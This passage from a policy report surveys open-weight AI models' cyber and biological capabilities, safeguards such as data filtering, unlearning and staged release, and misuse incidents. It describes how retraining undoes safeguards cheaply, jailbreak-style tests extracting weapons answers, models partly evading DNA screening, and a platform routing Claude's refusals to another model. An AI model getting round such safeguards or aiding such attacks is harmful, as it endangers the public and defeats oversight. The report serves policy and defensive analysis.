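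The agencies published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. Outsiders had a short time to test the model before the release became irreversible. Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

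Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and its weights followed in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, the model matched Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although Claude Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

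One of the networks represents a small company that follows basic security advice, with up-to-date machines and real-time antivirus software. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on this network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That is too few attempts to show that Kimi is better. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

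*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and that each successful Kimi run cost about $42. Kimi refused nothing in the tests, so an attacker could use the released version to get abilities that Anthropic tries to keep from users of Mythos 5.

If an attacker can try again after each failure, a success rate of three in ten is enough to be dangerous. Three independent attempts would give about a 66% chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders.

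### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the older closed model that a new open one matches, and counting the months between their releases. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the overall lag at about three months on 3 December. He compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best publicly available closed models, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) put the lag on cyber at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

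AISI has tracked the lag in cyber capabilities for longer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The December results suggest that the lag has stayed about the same since July, while both open and closed models have improved.

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag |
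|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity than overall. The two latest estimates suggest the opposite for open models as a group, but they differ partly because they cover different models. Epoch AI published its figure before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka's calculation includes.

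Results also depend on the type of test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that each tested one cyber skill, but nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long plan. AISI gives the second result less weight because the test used only a few networks. Reflection saw a similar weakness when it gave open models 50 hacking challenges. The best two solved 31, but no model solved more than six of the 14 hard ones, and only one solved the single expert challenge.

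Developers can also tune a model for well-known public tests, which makes the lag look shorter. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspects that Kimi K3 was tuned this way. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison, but GLM-5.2's results on CAISI's private software test also suggest that public tests can make the lag look shorter than it is.

The measured gap between two models can also depend on which release date is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, and Moonshot first offered it about four months after Mythos 5 was released, but didn't release the weights until about five months after. The later date matters more for misuse, because Moonshot controlled the model until it released the weights.

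These figures all describe how long open models took to catch up in the past. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jump closed models had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that open models largely did so within a few months.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare, because those with access to the best closed models can look for flaws and fix them before attackers can download a model of similar ability. Once that model is available, defenders may also face more attacks, because open models can be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less capable.

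Because open models lag behind closed ones, tests of closed models give legislators early warning of what open models will soon be able to do. The lag is too short for legislators to start writing a law after the warning arrives. New York's amended act will take effect nine months after the governor signed it, which is longer than any of the 2026 estimates of the lag. To act in time, a state would need rules already in place that apply once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

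The lag also differs by country. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The most capable open models therefore come from the companies that states will find hardest to regulate. Clark points out that most AI policy relies on a few companies keeping control of their models.

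### Biological and chemical results for current open models

There is less evidence on biology and chemistry. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* has some of the most detailed results for current open-weight models. The human scores in the table are roughly what a typical expert gets.

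| Test | Human experts | Beam | Best open model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Chemistry relevant to weapons | Not given | 62.4% | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) |

Reflection also had the models use software tools on two tasks related to ordering DNA. In one, the models designed DNA pieces that could later be joined together, and three models succeeded at every attempt. In the other, they tried to get a hazardous sequence past the kind of safety screening that DNA suppliers use, and Kimi K3 had the best average score, 46.2%. Each task used only ten sequences, and nobody ordered or made any DNA.

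Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" despite the model's high scores. It gives that rating when a model does not materially add to the threat from comparable open models. All 13 models had beaten the expert score on the human-pathogen test, so another that did so added little to the threat. The rating is a reasonable judgment of marginal risk. It also shows that the baseline has risen so far that expert-level scores no longer count against a release.

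Reflection based the rating partly on a trial in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, but one person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points. Twenty people are too few to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model materially helps novices.

The chemistry evidence is weaker still. Reflection's capability score comes from 408 four-option multiple-choice questions, which exclude anything too sensitive to publish. The test includes no practical task. A high score shows that a model knows relevant chemistry, but is little evidence that it could guide someone through making a weapon.

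Many recent safety results for open models measure behaviour instead of ability. Reflection found that Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, and that ten of the other 12 models refused at most 35.9%. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on another family of open models, covers 88 sets of safety tasks in chat and 311 tasks for agents, some of them harmless. Such results matter for people who use a model as released, but are much less informative about what someone could do with it after removing the refusals.

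The government assessments do not fill this gap. CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions, but did not test the model's capabilities in hazardous biology or chemistry. The published assessments of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro cover only cybersecurity, including how well Kimi K3.1 Pro can attack a company network. Legislators have no comparable government measurement of how much Kimi K3.1 Pro could help with a biological or chemical weapon, and Reflection's comparison does not include that model.

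Reflection ran its biology tests with the models' recommended settings, so the scores do not show what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the models, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. It also left out the 172 virology questions that need images. Its trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection says it is only beginning laboratory trials, for more capable models.

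## Safeguards available for downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can build safeguards into them beforehand and control who gets the model and when. Other safeguards don't depend on the developer. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can check what a customer orders, whichever AI model the customer used.

Casper and colleagues warn that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards built into any model's weights. A safeguard can still be useful if the retraining is expensive or if an attacker would struggle to find the necessary data.

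### Refusal training, unlearning and tamper resistance

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves most of its dangerous knowledge in place, so a user who has the weights can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. The training still protects against people who run the model without modifying it.

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The developer trains a finished model further so that it performs badly on a hazardous topic and normally on others. One common method from 2024, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text towards random values. Circuit breaking, from the same year, moves that response away from what it was before the extra training. Both methods cost much less than training a new model.

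These methods seem to hide knowledge more than they remove it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back after very little further training, even on unrelated material.

Also in 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a form of tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates attacks on the model and adjusts the weights to make those attacks less effective. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), other researchers later found that the method held up poorly against real retraining and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

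Researchers often measure a safeguard's durability in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and its weights change slightly. Inventors of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens. The outside tests deserve more trust, because an inventor may not think of every attack. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can run a thousand at little extra cost.

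### How data filtering works

Data filtering keeps hazardous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it and there is less hidden knowledge to recover. The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by a team from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

The team designed a filter with two stages. In the first, a program searches each document for terms typical of the biology papers the team wanted to exclude. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the work. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data. In the second stage, a classifier, which is a small language model trained to tell the unwanted papers from ordinary biology, determines which of the remaining documents to keep.

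Word searches take little computing, and about 92% of documents never reached the classifier. Filtering more than 400 million documents took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and discarded about 5% of that phase's documents. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little, so they also discarded a lot of harmless biology.

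To measure the effect, the researchers used a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

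The team then attacked its own models by retraining them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the circuit-breaking methods withstood. One type of attack on the models' internal processing raised their multiple-choice scores but failed in the harder format.

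Filtering also kept hazardous knowledge out of the models when the researchers retrained them on harmless Wikipedia articles, whereas circuit breaking soon stopped working. This matters for honest users, such as a clinic that adapts a model to its own notes, because they could weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

### The price of undoing a filter

Ten thousand steps, or 305 million tokens, is about one part in 1,800 of the text used to train the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. This assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

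O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier but think data may be a stronger one. The organisers of the public biology test spent more than $200,000 on its questions and datasets, including the text used in these attacks. Assembling truly dangerous material could be harder, because it would take expertise that many attackers lack. But the team says nobody yet understands how the effort put into a dataset affects the result, so the size of this barrier is a guess.

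One skilled group could retrain a model and share it with everyone else. A filter therefore has to withstand the most capable group willing to do this, and the typical attacker's skill matters much less.

### Text from outside the model

A model can still use information about a topic supplied in a prompt, even if that topic was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each one. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the supplied text, as intended, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together.

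This is a serious limitation, since many AI systems now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text could read it themselves, so the model may add little. The study of novices by Zhang and colleagues offers some support for this. AI made no clear difference on the one exercise where the organisers gave everyone the source paper.

However, a novice may not know what to search for or how to apply what they find. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than beginners, and the same may be true of models. A filtered model might then be a poor research assistant even with access to the whole internet. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

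O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about the hazardous topics. This barely slowed later attacks, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that even false documents familiarised the models with the subject.

### Later tests of filtering

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and reported a 33% fall in harmful knowledge. The model's score on a four-option test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the 33% refers to the fall in the model's lead over guessing, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to lose, so the effect on a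 stronger model is hard to predict. The filter did no significant damage to other abilities, but the researchers didn't test whether retraining could undo its effect.

They also found that a filter that does well in trials can still work badly in use. The classifier that was best at recognising artificial examples of harmful text needed too much computing power to run on every document, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

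OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with a focus on hazardous biology, according to its model card, as quoted by Fortune (2025). Casper and colleagues report that the filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's own worst-case study. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because developers rarely publish how much they removed or how. In the Fortune article, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI says that companies keep training details secret because of competition and copyright concerns.

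Rathi and Radford (2026) have since tested a more precise filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They hid individual words and phrases, so a news article could stay in the training data without its one medical sentence. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their performance fell slightly in biology but not in subjects further from medicine.

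Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was harder to undo than unlearning, but the margin depended on the type of filter. Undoing the word-level filter took 13 times as much retraining text as undoing RMU. Undoing the document-level filter took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even after material on that subject has been filtered from its training data. In the same study, models trained with the word-level filter learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, but models trained with whole documents removed had trouble telling which questions to refuse.

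In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, this raised the amount of retraining needed to undo the safeguard about twentyfold, from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, which is still only about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. General ability suffered little, though the model got somewhat worse at biology.

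Maiwald and colleagues tested a different kind of model, which predicts missing parts of proteins instead of words. Biologists use such models to study and design proteins, and developers typically publish the weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse on viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. Most of the relevant data was already public, so an attacker wouldn't face the data barrier that O'Brien and colleagues hope for.

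| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Material removed | How the filter held up against retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Substantial resistance for up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 1.5 to 13 times as long as unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Undone for less than $80 |
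| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Undone with 0.1 million tokens, or 2.1 million with suppression |

The figures of 0.1 million and 305 million tokens are not directly comparable because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of such articles long before it learns the facts in them. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, which is closer to what an attacker would want. They also used a larger model and a different subject. Until researchers agree on a measure, a claim that a filter "resists" a certain number of tokens is not very informative by itself.

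The later studies all found that filtering removes more ability, relative to an unfiltered model, as models get larger. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found this in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The evidence on durability is less consistent. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining to regain the ability, as a share of their original training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

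None of the models in the table is close to the frontier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that learn more from each example need stricter filters, or whether they could work out dangerous facts from harmless text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering promising for open-weight models but warns that it is costly, makes errors and can damage a dataset.

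Filtering may help least against cyberattacks, where open models have shown the clearest dangerous abilities. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to exploit it or to fix it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. A filter strict enough to make a model bad at hacking might also make it bad at programming, and few developers would accept that.

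### Controlling the release

Developers can also limit who gets a model. The table shows whom each measure binds and when it stops working.

| Measure | Whom it binds | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Everyone outside the company | When the developer publishes the weights |
| Withholding a version | Everyone outside the company | If someone steals the weights or publishes an equivalent |
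| Download for approved users only | Everyone, at first | When one approved user shares a copy |
| Licence terms | Cooperative users, and companies worth suing | When a user ignores them |
| Companion filter model | Cooperative users | When a user switches it off |
| Checks by a hosting site | People who use that site | When a copy appears elsewhere |
| Checks by a cloud provider | That provider's customers | When a user changes provider or buys hardware |

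Staged access and withholding a version of the model restrict even people who intend harm, because those people don't have the weights. Limiting downloads to approved users does the same until one of those users shares a copy. People who intend harm can ignore or avoid the other measures.

In staged access, a developer gives progressively larger groups access to a model and watches for problems before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, citing the model's potential for both defence and attack. Selected security partners first tested the model in a controlled setting. Z.AI then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework that gives this example, so the account comes from the company itself.

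Staged release takes a developer some time and delays the benefits of openness, but it lets defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have their own copies. The developer can also change its plans if testers find something alarming, so staging helps most if the developer is willing to stop. The protection ends once the weights are released.

Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three zones on that basis. A developer would publish green-zone models in full, restrict or stage access to yellow-zone models, and suspend the release of red-zone models until a new evaluation. They argue that an open-weight model should be treated more strictly than an equally capable closed one, because the closed model's developer can still monitor and restrict its use. The framework is voluntary, and developers judge which zone their own models belong in.

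A company might publish a weaker version of its model and keep the most capable one on its own servers, which is less drastic than withholding the model entirely. Roland and colleagues developed a more selective method, in which the network has a small removable module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology material, for example, mainly changes the virology module. The developer could then remove that module before publishing the weights, and give vetted biologists access to the complete model on its own servers.

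In tests, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the data and better than unlearning. It also took less training, since one run produced five versions of the model that would otherwise have needed five runs. But the retraining tests used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover some of the missing ability. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the method, says nobody has tried it at frontier scale and none of its Claude models uses it. The tests measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could do real tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to general knowledge to remove separately.

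Other proposals would let people run a model without giving them full access to it. The developer could keep part of the network on its own servers, tie the model to approved hardware, or distribute it in encrypted form. Splitting a model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Casper and colleagues report that one type of encryption works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has. They regard these methods as possible intermediate stages before an open release, since a user who can't run the whole model independently doesn't really have an open-weight model.

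Licences are a much weaker safeguard, because breaching a contract won't deter someone planning a serious crime. They can influence companies with a reputation and assets to lose, and they give a hosting site a reason to remove a copy. Both effects depend on the terms staying attached to the model, and Tse and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions often go missing when people modify a model and upload it again.

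Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released filter models alongside their open models to screen requests and answers. These filters are useful to a business that wants to run a safe customer service, and they can prevent accidental harm.

Hosting sites are better placed to act than the original developer because they can see and remove what people upload. They could also require people to identify themselves before downloading the riskiest models. But according to Casper and colleagues, sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find all the models that break their rules. Checking thousands of altered models takes computing power, and a misleading name can hide what a model is for.

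Tse and colleagues think that tracing a model's origins can make anonymous misuse harder, even if a determined person can defeat it. Developers can put a hidden watermark in the weights, and researchers can compare two models to see whether one descends from the other. But watermarks may not survive common modifications, and mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods.

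Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, which few people can run on their own machines. A provider could verify customers who rent enough computing power to run or retrain one. This would be less useful for smaller models because, at the price Maiwald and colleagues estimate for undoing a filter, an attacker's bill would look like that of any student or small business. Monitoring customers more closely would reduce the privacy that leads hospitals and law firms to choose open models.

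### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a full section. Some of those passages were about later training rather than the original data. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering with the model. None of the ten reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace copies.

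These figures cover only disclosed safeguards, and developers may use others without writing about them. Practice has also changed since the figures were collected, as the staged release of GLM-5.3 shows. Still, buyers and regulators can't credit a developer for protections they don't know about. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models, because the work is costly and the results are never complete.

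### DNA screening and other outside defences

Some defences work regardless of which model an attacker has. The main example in biology is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories often buy DNA from specialist companies, which make it to match a sequence the customer sends. Before making the DNA, a company can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order.

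Suppliers can still screen DNA orders after a new model is published, because an attacker needs a physical product as well as advice. Screening burdens suppliers and delays legitimate customers' orders. Its main weakness is uneven coverage, since a customer refused by one supplier may find another that doesn't check. AI may also make screening harder, since some open models had partial success in Reflection's test at getting a hazardous sequence past such checks.

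US federal policy has mainly promoted the screening of synthetic DNA orders through research funding. A framework issued by the White House science office in 2024 required researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, before that requirement had become routine, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. At that point no federal statute required private suppliers to screen, and a buyer without federal funding could legally buy from one that didn't. Because the funding rule rests on executive policy, a president can tighten or drop it without a vote in Congress.

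Governments and scientists could also restrict access to some biological data. Maiwald and colleagues found that when they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, their models did worse mainly on those families. The models couldn't easily make up for the missing data with what they knew about other viruses. If researchers kept data on newly discovered dangerous pathogens under controlled access, a developer could leave it out of training and an attacker would have trouble adding it back. Such controls can do little about sequences that are already public, and they would slow some legitimate research.

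DNA screening doesn't help against chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The nearest equivalent for cyberattacks is fixing software flaws before attackers find them. Open-weight models can help with that, as they helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in. Tse and colleagues consider this kind of resilience when deciding whether a model should be released, so the same weights might be acceptable in a well-defended society but too dangerous in a poorly defended one. They add that open models reduce overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than the models improve and spread to attackers.

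## Incident reports and expert forecasts

Police, prosecutors and AI companies have described cases in which someone consulted an AI model about a weapon or an attack. When they name the model, it is almost always a closed one. This is partly because closed services keep records that investigators can read, so the cases are poor evidence of whether open-weight models are more or less dangerous than closed ones.

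### Attacks and plots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. A coroner later reported that he had shot himself seconds before the explosion (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025). Police said he had used ChatGPT, a closed service, to work out how much explosive he needed and where to buy fireworks. OpenAI replied that the chatbot gave "information already publicly available on the internet" along with warnings (ABC News, 2025). OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since anyone can look up where to buy fireworks. The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said it was the first case he knew of in the US in which ChatGPT had helped someone build such a device (MPR News, 2025).

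On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from "an AI chat application" showing that he had researched powerful explosives almost four months earlier. The department does not name the application or describe its answers. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the system as an "unknown large language model", so it could have been open or closed. Public sources have covered explosives of this kind for decades. Prosecutors allege that another man shipped Bartkus about 180 pounds of a precursor chemical and stayed at his house while the two ran experiments. If so, the chemicals and the accomplice probably mattered more than the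 chatbot.

A third case concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A year later Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had told the man accused of killing two people what ammunition to use and when to strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026). General advice on ammunition is easy to find elsewhere, but advice on when to strike, if ChatGPT gave it, is closer to the tailored help that a search engine doesn't provide.

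The case closest to the weapons that worry state legislators is an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which police in India broke up in November 2025. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, cites a private firm's assessment that the main suspect, a doctor, researched ingredients and suppliers using ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot. As Alexe describes it, the assessment does not name the chatbot. Investigators concluded that the doctor had not managed to isolate any ricin. Alexe also cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally made crude, impure preparations. Help finding suppliers would not have solved that problem.

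None of these accounts shows that an attacker would have failed without AI. The weapons clause in the state laws does not cover ordinary bombs or guns, so the first three cases would fall outside it no matter how many people had died.

### What AI companies report

The biological cases that made the news in September 2026 come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The users in all five cases were working scientists, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. It was concerned that they had evaded its controls and that their research could serve either medicine or weapons.

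| Subject of the research | Help that Claude gave | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus, including changes that could make it more dangerous | Editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Bird flu and its adaptation to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the user on Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work |
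| Venoms, with painkillers among the stated aims | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Largely did not block the work |
| Redesigned toxins | Computer-based design and progress reports | Largely did not block the work |

Anthropic judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help in the bird flu case. It presents the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, but says the cases do not show an imminent threat. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques, so outsiders cannot check its judgment.

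The chikungunya case is the most relevant to open models. The scientists reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The case is direct evidence that strict safeguards on one model can push users to another. Anthropic does not say whether the competitor's model was open-weight, though an open-weight model would suit this purpose well because it needs no account.

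The case is also evidence that closed models still have some advantage over open ones. These researchers could have downloaded capable open-weight models for free, yet they went to considerable trouble to use Claude, presumably because they thought it was better for at least some of the work.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, said after the disclosure that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools with this level of biological ability, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about access to its most advanced biological capabilities. The conclusion may be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in it because it sells access to closed models.

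Anthropic describes more advanced efforts outside biology. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to write rocket guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

The clearest record of completed harm is in cybercrime. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude in a series of break-ins. In one, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. In another, they used a software provider's systems to reach the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. One attacker spent about three weeks using a stolen access key to an AI service run by Anthropic or another company. These crimes happened despite closed models and active monitoring, although Anthropic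 eventually found the activity and cut off the accounts.

*Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT since summer 2025 how to make biological weapons or poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. The total may include people who were curious or testing the system, and the guides could have been wrong even if they were easy to follow.

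Testers from the security firm Mindgard have also obtained weapons-related answers from two of Moonshot's Kimi models, according to Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report. The testers had not shown that the answers would work. They emailed Moonshot in July, but say the company got in touch only after the BBC contacted it for comment. Moonshot began an internal review, said it welcomed outside input, and said its own evaluations had generally found "a high refusal rate for these types of requests".

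Closed models have similar weaknesses. Dance reported in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that scientists had shown the New York Times weapons-related answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Successful tests of this kind on open and closed models show that refusals can fail, but not which type fails more often, because the testers did not give both types the same requests under the same conditions.

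### Why open models rarely appear in the record

Closed services usually keep their users' conversations. US law treats these like other electronic data, such as phone logs, so prosecutors can subpoena them (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). The company can also search the conversations, which is how Anthropic found its cases.

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, its developer has no logs to search for misuse, and so nothing to report. Police might find the conversations on a seized computer, but they would usually need a suspect first. Alexe warns that the early stages of a plot may now take place in settings like this, where the authorities struggle to detect them.

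One of Anthropic's cases involved both kinds of model. A researcher based in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic could describe the work done with Claude in detail, including the number of versions, but could say little about the other model, which it knew about only because the researcher was also using Claude.

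The contrast is less sharp in practice because some providers of closed services agree to keep no record of certain business customers' conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with such an agreement to hide its content. And a company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can keep logs.

A simple sum shows why the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of misuses. If N people misuse one type of model, and companies or investigators detect and publish a share d of those cases, then:

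published cases = N × d

Nobody knows what share of cases is published for closed or open models, and the comparison between them depends on those shares. Suppose there are 50 published cases for closed models and one for open models. If 10% of cases are published for both, the true totals are 500 and 10. If 50% are published for closed models and 0.5% for open ones, the true totals are 100 and 200, so open models have more cases.

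Even the true totals would not show which type of model is riskier. A service with more users will tend to have more misusers, and a thousand idle questions about poison may matter less than one competent attempt. Some people would also have succeeded without any model. The published cases are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose its examples for being notable and a company that looks harder for misuse will tend to report more of it.

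A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. A successful mass attack would be hard to miss, so the absence of one is still some evidence of safety. But failed attempts, early planning and small crimes involving a privately run model could go unrecorded.

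### Forecasts of biological risk

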